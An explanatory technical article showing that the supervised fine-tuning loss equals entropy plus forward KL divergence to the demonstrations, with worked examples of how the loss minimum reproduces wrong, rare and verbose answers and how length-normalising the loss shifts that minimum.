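# Cross-entropy as forward KL divergence: why supervised fine-tuning imitates every demonstrated behaviour

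## What supervised fine-tuning trains a model to do

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and adjust a language model to give those answers a higher probability. SFT follows pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text from the web, and is usually the first step in turning a text predictor into an assistant. SFT minimises cross-entropy, which differs only by a constant from forward KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. At the minimum, the model reproduces every behaviour in the examples, including mistakes, in the same proportions. Researchers disagree about how far this happens in practice and what developers should do about it.

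### Tokens, prompts and demonstrations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given any text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate an answer, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication. Write x for the prompt (the text that the model receives), y for an answer, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. For an answer of three tokens:

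π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂)

If the three factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.36. The probability shrinks quickly as answers get longer. A model that assigns 99 percent probability to each of 500 successive tokens assigns less than 1 percent to the complete answer. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Because any exact wording is so improbable, they also tend to think about kinds of answer, such as all those that reach the right result or all those that refuse. A distinct kind of answer with noticeable probability is called a mode.

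A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is often not what a user wants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how a large pretrained model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with an executive order, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar year 2009. A model with further training gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

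SFT is the simplest way to bring about such a change. It trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts. At each token of a demonstration, the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make that token more probable, given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it. Lambert points out that the loss, the number that training is meant to lower, is the same as in pretraining. The text is different, though, and developers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. Nothing in the procedure marks one demonstration as better than another.

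### Who writes the demonstrations

At first, people wrote most of the demonstrations. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. Meta stopped collecting examples for its chat models at 27,540, according to its technical report, *Llama 2* (2023).

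Other models now write many of the demonstrations. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used a "teacher" model to write the answers for a set of 1.2 million examples. They sampled several answers to the same question, so one prompt can come with many different demonstrations. This technique can enlarge a data source sixteenfold or more.

Some of the differences between those demonstrations are matters of taste. Lambert prints two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence, and the other is a long guide with headings, numbered steps and bullet points. A demonstrator could reasonably submit either. Other differences are matters of quality. *Llama 2* reports that even proficient annotators vary a good deal in how they write, and that a fine-tuned model picks up this variety, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation".

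Some demonstrations are wrong. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, trained models for programming contests on solutions that other models had written. For each task, they ran several candidate programs on the same inputs and took the majority output as correct. They then selected the program that did best on a weighted set of those tests, with a further check on held-out tests. When people audited 150 of the resulting tasks, the selected solution was correct in 87.3 percent of them, so about one demonstration in eight was still faulty. A computer can check a contest program by running it, but there is no such check for an essay or a piece of advice, and people don't fully agree on which of those are good. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors who had passed a screening test agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time when they compared answers.

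A prompt therefore has a distribution of answers. The demonstration distribution, p(y|x), is how often the demonstrators give answer y to prompt x. Suppose a large group of people answer "What is 7 × 8?", and 80 percent write 56 while 20 percent write 54. Then p is 0.8 for 56 and 0.2 for 54. Many datasets have only one demonstration per prompt, so counting the answers to each prompt doesn't give p. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so if one in five multiplications in the dataset has a wrong answer, the wrong answers affect the parameters along with the correct ones.

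### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three related quantities describe how p and π compare. Each is an average of natural logarithms, and each uses minus the logarithm of an outcome's probability to measure how unexpected that outcome is. An outcome with probability 1 scores 0, one with probability 0.5 scores 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 scores 4.61.

Entropy is the average of this score when the answers come from p and p also supplies the probabilities:

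H(p) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x)

The sum runs over all possible answers. Entropy measures how uncertain an answer is before anyone has seen it. It is zero if all demonstrators give the same answer, and it grows as their answers spread out. For the 80/20 split it is 0.50.

Cross-entropy also averages over the demonstrators' answers, but takes the probabilities from the model:

H(p, π) = −Σ p(y|x) log π(y|x)

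Cross-entropy is low when the model gives high probability to what the demonstrators wrote. Suppose four in five demonstrators wrote 56 and the other one wrote 54. If the model gives 99 percent to 56 and 1 percent to 54, the cross-entropy is 0.93, and nearly all of that comes from the demonstrator who wrote 54.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average gap between the two sets of log-probabilities:

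KL(p‖π) = Σ p(y|x) [log p(y|x) − log π(y|x)]

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.43. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a true distance, though people often call it one. Swapping p and π in the example gives 0.18.

The gap between forward and reverse KL widens as the model assigns less probability to the minority answer. In the table, the demonstrators' split stays at 80/20 and only the model's probabilities change.

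| Model's probability for 54 | KL(p‖π) | KL(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.01% | 1.34 | 0.22 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.22 |

### Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL, KL(p‖π), is shown in the middle column. It is an average over demonstrations, so each answer is weighted by how often the demonstrators give it, and an answer they never give contributes nothing. Putting some probability on 63 therefore raises the forward KL only indirectly, by leaving less probability for 56 and 54.

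Reverse KL is KL(π‖p), the last column. It is an average over the model's outputs, so an answer that the model never produces adds nothing to the sum, however common it is among the demonstrators. The sum is infinite if the model produces any answer that the demonstrators never give. Computing it requires samples from the model and an estimate of how likely the demonstrators would be to give each one, which a file of demonstrations does not directly supply.

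Forward KL is mode-covering, meaning that it heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to something that the target does. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states this as a bound. If the demonstrators give a group of answers any nonzero share of their probability, forward KL grows without limit as the model's share for that group shrinks towards zero, whatever the model does elsewhere. Some writers call this property "inclusive", as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

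Reverse KL is mode-seeking (or "exclusive"), meaning that it allows the model to miss modes but penalises outputs that the target rarely produces. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) uses the standard illustration, in which the target has two peaks and the model can form only one. Under forward KL, the model's peak widens to cover both, which puts some probability in the valley between them, where the target has little. Under reverse KL, the model's peak covers just one of the target's peaks. This difference depends on the model being too simple to match the target. A model that could match p exactly would bring both divergences to zero at the same point, as in the 20 percent row of the table.

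### Reward and reinforcement learning

A reward is a score for an answer, and it can come from a person, an automatic checker or a trained model. Wu and colleagues ran each program their model wrote and used the fraction of tests it passed as the reward. For open-ended requests, where no test exists, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, then trained a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A reward depends on the answer, not on how many people gave it. A checker for multiplication would score 56 as right and 54 as wrong even if most of the demonstrators had written 54.

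Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn more reward. The model generates answers, each answer receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This training is on-policy, meaning it uses answers sampled from the model being trained (a "policy" is a model viewed as a way of choosing actions). Lambert adds that practitioners use "on-policy" loosely and often apply it to answers from a slightly earlier version of the same model. In ordinary SFT, the text comes from a source other than the model being trained.

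A learned reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model can drift into text that scores well without being any good. Developers commonly guard against this with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the model from which reward training starts, which is often the product of SFT. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model and the number β sets how tightly the penalty binds. The model being trained stands first in this divergence, so the average runs over its own outputs. The full objective, reward included, is itself equivalent to a reverse KL, though towards a different target from p.

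### Resemblance and good answers

Ouyang and colleagues called the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". SFT narrows the gap by replacing the web page with an answer that somebody wrote for the purpose, but it keeps the same form of objective. The loss still falls as the model comes to resemble the source of its training data, which is now a group of demonstrators who disagree, make mistakes and sometimes write too much.

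A user who asks for 7 × 8 wants 56 every time. But the SFT loss is lower for a model that answers 54 in a fifth of cases than for one that always answers 56, whose loss is infinite (bottom row of the table). Real training rarely reaches either extreme, and it takes experiments to find out how closely real models follow the demonstrators' proportions. Still, the model with the lower loss here is not the one the user wants, and researchers have taken four positions on what follows from this.

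- Some hold that imitation should only give the model a start, and that a reward should then decide which answers it gives, as Ouyang and colleagues did on the pattern of a 2020 study of summarisation.
- Others consider the loss sound and blame the demonstrations, which developers can filter, correct or choose with more care.
- A third group would reverse the divergence, so that the model can concentrate on the demonstrators' main modes and let the rest go.
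- The last position is that the direction of KL explains rather little, and that the target distribution matters more: the distribution at which an objective reaches its minimum if the model can represent it, an idea around which *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) organises its account of SFT.

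## Why token-level cross-entropy equals forward KL to the demonstrations

The cross-entropy loss that SFT minimises is the sum of the entropy of the demonstrators' answers and the forward KL divergence from the demonstrators to the model. Changing the model doesn't affect the entropy, so any change that lowers the loss lowers the KL by the same amount.

### The identity

Take one prompt x and one demonstrated answer y. Adding and subtracting log p(y|x) leaves the loss on that answer unchanged:

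−log π(y|x) = −log p(y|x) + [log p(y|x) − log π(y|x)]

Now average both sides over the demonstrators' answers, weighting each answer by p(y|x). The left side becomes the cross-entropy. On the right, the first term becomes the entropy and the bracket becomes the forward KL:

H(p, π) = H(p) + KL(p‖π)

Training covers many prompts, so the last step is to average over them:

expected loss = average over x of H(p) + average over x of KL(p‖π)

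*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* proves the identity in this form. Because the model's parameters appear only in the KL term, cross-entropy and forward KL have the same gradient for all parameter values, and the same parameters minimise both.

In the multiplication example, when the model gives 56 a probability of 99 percent, the cross-entropy of 0.93 is the sum of the entropy, 0.50, and the KL, 0.43. If the model instead matches the demonstrators' 80/20 split, the KL falls to zero and the loss falls to the entropy of 0.50. When demonstrators disagree, the loss can therefore be above zero even when training is finished.

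### Where the minimum lies

That KL divergence is zero at π = p and positive everywhere else is known as Gibbs' inequality. The proof needs one fact about logarithms: log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = π(y|x)/p(y|x), and let the sums run over the answers that demonstrators sometimes give:

−KL(p‖π) = Σ p log(π/p) ≤ Σ p (π/p − 1) = Σ π − 1 ≤ 0

The last step holds because the model's probabilities for those answers can't add up to more than 1. Equality requires π = p for every answer the demonstrators give, which leaves no probability for anything else. For 7 × 8, the minimum is therefore reached when the model puts 80 percent on 56, 20 percent on 54 and nothing on 63. To reach the overall minimum, the model must match the demonstrators in this way on every prompt that occurs in training. Prompts that never occur don't directly constrain it.

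This assumes that some setting of the parameters produces p. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out that in general none does. The best available parameters then give the distribution with the smallest forward KL from p among those the model can produce, and this is where mode-covering affects the result.

### From whole answers to tokens

So far y has stood for a complete answer, but training works token by token. The two agree because the probability of an answer is a product. Write y₍<t₎ for the tokens before position t. Then

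log π(y|x) = Σ log π(yₜ|x, y₍<t₎)

where the sum runs over the positions in the answer. Adding up the token losses gives exactly the loss on the whole answer. (Many programs then divide by the number of tokens, which changes how much each answer counts.)

The demonstrators' probabilities factorise in the same way, so the KL divergence splits up too:

KL(p‖π) = Σ average over y₍<t₎ from p of KL(next token under p ‖ next token under π)

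Each term compares two distributions over the next token, given the same prefix (the prompt and the answer so far). The prefixes come from p, meaning demonstrators wrote them.

Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time. This example omits the token that ends the answer. Both demonstrated answers, 56 and 54, begin with 5, so the demonstrators give 5 a probability of 1 as the first digit. They then give 6 a probability of 0.8 and 4 a probability of 0.2. Suppose the model gives 5 a probability of 0.9 as the first digit and, after a 5, gives 6 a probability of 0.7 and 4 a probability of 0.3.

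- The first digit contributes log(1/0.9) = 0.105.
- The second contributes 0.8 × log(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.3) = 0.026.
- The sum is 0.131. Computing the KL directly from the model's probabilities for the two complete answers, 0.63 and 0.27, gives the same number.

Training on prefixes from the demonstrations is called teacher forcing. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, equates it with behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy what an expert did in each situation the expert met. Sun derives the SFT objective twice, once from next-token KL and once from KL between complete answers. Starting from KL between distributions over partial answers gives a different loss, which puts more weight on early tokens because they belong to more partial answers. Sun suggests that this weighting could help avoid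 compounding errors.

### After the model's own mistakes

In the digit example, the model begins a tenth of its answers with something other than 5. No demonstration begins this way, so the KL has no term for what comes next. After a 4, the model could write 8, stop or produce gibberish, and its loss on this prompt would be the same. Training on other prompts affects what it writes after a 4 only through the shared parameters.

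The loss does limit how often a model gives an answer that no demonstrator would give. The probability is at most 1 − e^(−KL). In the example, the KL is 0.131, so the limit is 12 percent, and the true probability is 10 percent. But the KL of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so small errors add up. A model with a 0.1 percent chance at each token of writing something no demonstrator would write has a 39 percent chance of doing so at least once in 500 tokens.

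The damage from an error depends on whether the model recovers. If each error stayed isolated, a 500-token answer would contain 0.5 wrong tokens on average. If the first error ruined everything after it, the average would be about 107 ruined tokens, and about 368 for a 1,000-token answer. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) gives a general worst case in which an error of at most ε per step on the teacher's prefixes can compound in proportion to L²ε over an answer of L tokens. This rate applies to errors summed over the steps. The paper states it for the distance between the distributions of complete answers, but that distance grows at most in proportion to Lε.

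*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured the effect in a model that handles images and text. This student model had learned from a larger teacher whose next-token probabilities were available. On 1,000 held-out examples with answers longer than 100 tokens, the researchers summed the KL between teacher and student along each answer, first on the reference prefixes and then on prefixes the student had written. The gap between the two totals widened with length.

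*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) disputes some researchers' conclusion that next-token prediction is limited in principle. It suggests that the errors seen in practice may come from the difficulty of getting close to p, because of the architecture, the data or the optimisation. The identity supports that reading, since a model with π = p generates only prefixes that the demonstrators would produce, and so never reaches those that the loss doesn't cover. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), if the range of possible models includes the target, the guarantee on the quality of generated text need not worsen with length, but if it doesn't, quality degrades as answers get longer. Real models are in the second case, so a low loss on demonstrations is weaker evidence about long answers than about short ones.

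### The gradient at each token

The match between π and p also shows up in the individual training steps. Before a model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, it computes a score for each, known as a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

πₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, and πₖ is the model's probability for that token after some particular prefix. Write pₖ for the share of demonstrators who continue with token k. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives log πₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), and because the pₖ add up to 1, the cross-entropy becomes

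loss = −Σ pₖ zₖ + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The derivative of the first part with respect to zₖ is −pₖ. The derivative of the second is e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), which is πₖ again. So

gradient for logit k = πₖ − pₖ

*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) uses a longer derivation that works out how every probability changes with every logit. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same formula for an arbitrary target distribution. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a token's logit rises when the model's probability for it is below the demonstrators' share and falls when it is above. All the gradients are zero only when πₖ = pₖ for every token.

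Each training step, however, uses a single demonstration in place of pₖ, with probability 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on all others. The gradient is then πₖ − 1 for the demonstrated token and πₖ for each of the others. The table gives the gradient for the logit of 6 as the second digit, at three stages of training.

| Demonstrated digit | Model gives 70% to 6 | Model gives 80% to 6 | Model gives 99% to 6 |
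|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (four in five demonstrations) | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.01 |
| 4 (one in five demonstrations) | +0.70 | +0.80 | +0.99 |
| Average | −0.10 | 0 | +0.19 |

At 80 percent, every demonstration still has a nonzero gradient. Four correct demonstrations each raise the logit a little, one wrong demonstration lowers it by four times as much, and the changes cancel. If the model becomes more certain of 6 than the demonstrators are, the correct demonstrations have almost no effect while a wrong one has nearly the largest effect possible, so on average training makes the model less accurate.

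*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) gives a practical case of such large gradients. It examined "confident conflicts", positions where a model is confident of one token but the demonstration has another. These were common when Qwen3-1.7B was given worked solutions by the larger Qwen3-8B, and generally uncommon when it was given its own. Many of the tokens were spaces, line breaks, digits and formatting symbols. A large gradient therefore means that the model did not expect the demonstrated token, which can happen even when the token does not affect the substance of the solution.

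Training can't set the logits in this formula one by one, because it changes parameters that affect the logits of every token after every prefix. The gradient for a parameter is the sum of πₖ − pₖ over all tokens and positions, with each term multiplied by the parameter's effect on that logit. This sum can be zero even when individual values of πₖ and pₖ differ, as happens at the minimum when the model can't represent p.

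### The demonstrators and the dataset

Everything above concerns the population of answers that the demonstrators would give if one could ask them indefinitely. Developers have a finite dataset instead. The identity still holds, but with the frequencies in the dataset, p̂, in place of p:

average loss on the dataset = H(p̂) + KL(p̂‖π)

The difference is large when each prompt has only one demonstration. If the dataset's one answer to "What is 7 × 8?" is 54, then p̂ gives 54 a probability of 1 and 56 a probability of 0. The entropy is zero, and so is the lowest possible loss. A model that minimises the loss on this dataset answers the prompt wrongly every time, whereas a model that minimises the population loss would answer it wrongly a fifth of the time. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* starts from the fact that the target at every position is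 the single observed token.

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 different multiplications with one demonstration each, 800 correct and 200 wrong. A model that stores every prompt separately can reach zero loss by repeating every demonstrated answer with certainty, including the wrong ones, but it learns nothing about new multiplications. At the other extreme, a model can produce both the right answer and the usual wrong answer to each problem, but can't distinguish the prompts that have faulty demonstrations. Training can then change only how often it gives the wrong answer. The loss is lowest when that rate is 20 percent, and the model gives wrong answers at the same rate on new multiplications.

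A trained language model lies between these. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* explains that nobody uses the dataset's own distribution because it gives every new text a probability of zero. A neural network gives similar internal representations to contexts with similar continuations, so what it learns from one context carries over to others. The gradient from a randomly drawn demonstration equals the population gradient on average (bottom row of the table), so a single pass through fresh demonstrations lowers the population loss. Repeated passes reuse the same demonstrations, and the model can start to fit individual answers.

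If π = p, the cross-entropy on fresh demonstrations equals the entropy of the model's own distribution, because both equal H(p). Comparing them partly tests whether the model matches p, without requiring us to know p. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) made this comparison for several sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, before and after SFT. The two quantities tracked each other on both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data, as the identity would suggest. However, a model can have the right amount of uncertainty and still spread it over the wrong answers.

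### Why training uses this loss

The link between fitting a model and KL divergence comes from statistics. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of −log π over the data. The quantity −log π is also used to score probability forecasts. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) credits this log score to Good in 1952 and gives KL as its divergence. The score is proper, meaning forecasters get their best expected result by stating the true probabilities. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) shows that every proper score has its own entropy and divergence. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) writes KL divergence as the expected log loss minus the entropy of the data source.

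Statisticians have many other divergences to choose from. A large family, the f-divergences, has the form

D_f(p‖π) = Σ π(y) f(t), with t = p(y)/π(y)

where f is a convex function (one that curves upwards) with f(1) = 0. The prompt is left out to keep the formulas short. Taking f(t) = t log t gives forward KL, f(t) = −log t gives reverse KL, and other choices give total variation and the Hellinger distance. Morimoto, Csiszár, and Ali and Silvey introduced the family independently, according to Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*.

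Among all of these, only forward KL has a gradient that one can compute from samples of p without knowing p's probabilities. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), a note on Suhas Kotha's website, gives a short proof:

1. Differentiate one term, π(y) f(t), with respect to π(y). The result is f(t) − t f′(t).
2. Rewrite the sum as an average over demonstrations. The gradient of π(y) is π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), and π(y) equals p(y)/t. The gradient of the divergence is therefore

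   Σ p(y) [f(t)/t − f′(t)] × gradient of log π(y)

3. Look at what this requires. Sampling demonstrations takes care of p(y) at the front, and the model supplies the gradient of log π(y). But the bracket depends on t, which contains p(y), and a file of demonstrations doesn't record p(y). The bracket must therefore be a constant, c.
4. Find every f for which f(t)/t − f′(t) = c.

For the last step, the note relies on a chat with Symbolab, an online mathematics solver. The answer is correct and easy to derive. Substituting g = f/t, so that f′ = g + t g′, reduces the equation to −t g′ = c. This gives g = −c log t + k and f = −c t log t + k t. The condition f(1) = 0 makes k zero, and convexity makes c negative for any divergence that isn't zero everywhere. So f is a positive multiple of t log t, which gives forward KL.

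Step 3 is slightly too strict. The bracket could also contain a term a/t, because the average of (1/t)∇log π over demonstrations is zero. This term adds a(1 − t) to f, which changes the divergence by a Σ(π − p). That change is also zero, so the conclusion stands.

Bregman divergences are a family that includes squared error. Apart from a term that doesn't involve π, a Bregman divergence is linear in p, so we can estimate the rest by averaging over samples from p. Jiao and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, KL is the only divergence that is both a Bregman divergence and an f-divergence, whatever the number of possible outcomes.

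The result explains why developers with only a file of demonstrations can't simply switch to reverse KL. The bracket for reverse KL is (1 − log t)/t, which requires p(y) for every answer. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* makes the same point about SFT and pretraining, in contrast to distillation from a teacher whose probabilities are available. One way to approximate the missing ratio, described by Sun, is to train a second network to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers. A perfect classifier outputs p/(p + π), from which t can be calculated. This method requires fresh answers from the model and an extra network, which introduces its own errors.

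Some losses outside the f-divergences also work with samples. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, trained language models with the Brier score, whose divergence is the sum of (p − π)², and with the related spherical score. Both depend on the model's whole distribution, not just its probability for the observed answer. Computing them over complete answers is infeasible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. The log score avoids this problem because it is the only strictly proper score that depends only on the probability of the observed outcome. Shao and colleagues applied the other two scores to one token at a time, so that the sum covers only the vocabulary. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B this way on 52,000 demonstrations and reported improvements over the log score.

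These losses differ from cross-entropy in how they treat a model that drops an answer altogether. If the demonstrators split 80/20 between 56 and 54 and the model always answers 56, forward KL is infinite but the Brier divergence is only 0.08. The minimum is in the same place for all of them, because every strictly proper score is best at π = p. A model that minimised the Brier loss would therefore also answer 54 in a fifth of cases.

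## What the minimum does with wrong, rare and verbose answers

Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution equals the demonstrators', so the model gives each answer, right or wrong, as often as they do. Suppose 60 percent of demonstrators answer a prompt correctly and briefly, 25 percent answer it correctly but verbosely, and 15 percent answer it wrongly. For simplicity, assume also that all answers of the same kind have identical wording. The model with the lowest loss then splits its answers 60/25/15. Its cross-entropy is 0.938 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is the entropy of the demonstrators' answers.

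Most users would prefer a model that splits its answers 98/1/1, because it is right 99 percent of the time and almost always brief. But its cross-entropy is 1.854, about twice the minimum, so further training on these demonstrations would make it wrong more often. The table shows where the loss comes from.

| Kind of answer | Demonstrators' share | Loss of the 60/25/15 model | Loss of the 98/1/1 model |
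|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 60% | 0.306 | 0.012 |
| Correct but verbose | 25% | 0.347 | 1.151 |
| Wrong | 15% | 0.285 | 0.691 |
| Total | 100% | 0.938 | 1.854 |

Nearly all of the second model's loss comes from the wrong and verbose answers, which it has almost stopped giving. The verbose answers add more because more demonstrators gave them.

### The cost of dropping a behaviour

Some of that loss is the cost of being brief. To find the cost of removing errors alone, put the wrong answers in one group and all the others in a second group. The KL divergence is then the sum of two parts: the divergence between the groups' shares, and the average divergence within the groups. The second part is never negative. So if the demonstrators give a group the share a and the model gives it the share b,

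KL(p‖π) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

This holds for any group of answers, however many wordings it contains. The two sides are equal when the model keeps the demonstrators' proportions within each group. In the example, a model that cuts wrong answers from 15 percent to 1 percent has a KL of at least 0.277. It reaches that minimum by giving the brief answer 69.9 percent of the time and the verbose one 29.1 percent, which preserves their ratio of 60 to 25.

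| Model's share of wrong answers | Lowest possible KL |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.270 |
| 30% | 0.061 |
| 15% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.070 |
| 1% | 0.277 |
| 0.1% | 0.614 |
| 0 | infinite |

A model that is wrong half the time can therefore have a lower loss than any model that is wrong 1 percent of the time. Similarly, the loss rises less if the model doubles the demonstrators' error rate than if it cuts that rate to a third.

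Below 1 percent, each tenfold cut adds about 0.35, so the bound grows slowly but without limit. A softmax never gives a token exactly zero probability, so a real model never reaches the bottom row.

With a difference of 0.277 nats per answer, a typical set of 1,000 demonstrations is about 10¹²⁰ times less probable under the model with fewer errors than under the 60/25/15 model, so maximum likelihood strongly favours the model with more errors. On a loss curve, however, the difference could be hard to spot. If answers are 200 tokens long and the demonstrators' varied wording gives each token an entropy of 0.5 nats, each answer has an entropy of 100 nats. Removing most of the errors adds less than 0.3 percent to that, so a developer who watched only the loss could hardly tell whether the model was wrong 15 percent of the time or 1 percent.

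In other settings, developers want this resistance to dropping things. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, trained an image generator to match a target distribution that gives higher-reward images more probability. They chose an objective with the mode-covering property of forward KL so that the model would keep producing many kinds of image rather than a few. Their objective preserves unusual images just as SFT preserves wrong answers, because both belong to the target. They also use Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the model's probability for an outcome can differ from the target's by at most √(KL/2). This guarantee is much weaker for large omissions than the bound above. For a model that never gives the wrong answers in the example, it shows only that the KL is at least 0.045, when the true value is infinite.

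### Frequency and correctness

These formulas contain no term for correctness. Suppose the answer key is mistaken, and the 15 percent of answers it marks wrong are the right ones. Correcting the key would lower the 60/25/15 model's measured accuracy from 85 percent to 15 percent, but it would not change the loss, its gradients or its minimum, because the demonstrations would be the same texts.

The loss depends only on how often demonstrators give an answer. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* explains that high probability in a language model means "typical, not correct", and applies the same distinction to calibration, the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The 60/25/15 model is perfectly calibrated about what a demonstrator will write next. The 15 percent it assigns to the wrong answer is the chance that a demonstrator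 will give that answer, not the chance that the answer is true.

If demonstrators' mistakes are scattered and their correct answers coincide, the most common answer is likely to be right. The minimum preserves that information, since the correct answers in the example still have 85 percent of the probability. It also preserves the errors, so sampling from the model will produce both correct and wrong answers.

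### Rare and undemonstrated answers

SFT protects rare behaviours less firmly than common ones against partial cuts, although the bound becomes infinite if any group with a nonzero share is removed entirely. When a is small, reducing a behaviour to a tenth of its share raises the loss by about 1.4a. If one demonstrator in 1,000 does something unusual, a model that does it a tenth as often adds 0.0014 nats to the loss, whereas a tenfold cut in the 15 percent of wrong answers adds 0.22. Getting rare behaviours right therefore does little to reduce the loss of a model that can't fit everything or that stops training early. The formula is the same whether the rare answer is a blunder or an unusually elegant solution.

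Answers that no demonstrator gives can also add little to the KL. If their total share is c, they can add as little as −log(1 − c). Suppose 15 percent of a model's answers are gibberish and the rest are split 60/25/15. Then 28 percent of its answers are wrong or meaningless, but its KL is only 0.163, compared with 0.277 for a model that cuts the wrong answers to 1 percent.

A network generalises from each text to similar ones, so training also raises the probability of sentences that nobody wrote, some of them plausible but false. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* cites a proof by Kalai and Vempala that a calibrated model must produce false statements at a rate on the order of the fraction of facts that occur exactly once in its training corpus. The proof holds for any architecture and any quality of data, so correcting every error in the corpus would not remove these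 falsehoods.

### Dividing the loss by the answer's length

So far, the loss on an answer has been the sum of its token losses. If a training program divides this sum by the number of tokens in the answer, the minimum moves. Write ℓ(y) for the length of answer y and leave out the prompt. The expected loss becomes

−Σ [p(y)/ℓ(y)] log π(y)

This is a constant times a cross-entropy in which p(y)/ℓ(y), rescaled to add up to 1, takes the place of p(y). By Gibbs' inequality, the minimum is at

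π(y) = [p(y)/ℓ(y)] / Σ [p(y′)/ℓ(y′)]

where the sum runs over all answers y′. Suppose demonstrators give a 20-token answer and a 200-token answer equally often. Their weights are 0.5/20 = 0.025 and 0.5/200 = 0.0025, so the model with the lowest loss gives the short answer 91 percent of the time and the long one 9 percent. With summed losses, it would give each of them half the time.

In the main example, suppose the brief answer and the wrong answer each have 20 tokens and the verbose one has 200. Dividing each answer's loss by its length changes the best split between brief, verbose and wrong answers from 60/25/15 to about 77/3/19. The model becomes briefer but is wrong more often than the demonstrators, because the short wrong answer also takes share from the verbose one. If the wrong answer has 200 tokens instead, the split is about 94/4/2.

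The usual practice is to divide the total loss by the number of answer tokens in the whole batch, the set of demonstrations used for one training step, rather than divide each answer's loss by its own length. The two are easy to confuse when a batch is too big for memory and the program processes it in pieces. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) describes such an error in the company's widely used Transformers library, which averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results. If each piece contains one answer, this is the same as dividing each answer's loss by its length. The correct procedure adds up the losses from all the pieces and divides once by the total number of tokens.

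Even the correct procedure has a slight bias towards short answers, because a batch with many long answers has a larger divisor. With answers of 20 and 200 tokens and two demonstrations per batch, the minimum gives 81 percent to the short answer and 19 percent to the long one. With 64 per batch, the split is about 51 to 49, so the effect hardly matters at normal batch sizes. Summing the losses without dividing removes it. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, generally used summed losses after averaging errors turned out to explain much of a gap between its models and others trained with different software.

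Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found the averaging error in three training programs: OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 46,000 worked solutions, with and without the error. Correcting it raised the average score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 49.1, and from 53.4 to 54.0 when they had already fixed a separate, more serious bug. These gains are close to the variation between repeated runs. The formula directly predicts a change in the model's mix of short and long answers, which benchmark scores don't measure.

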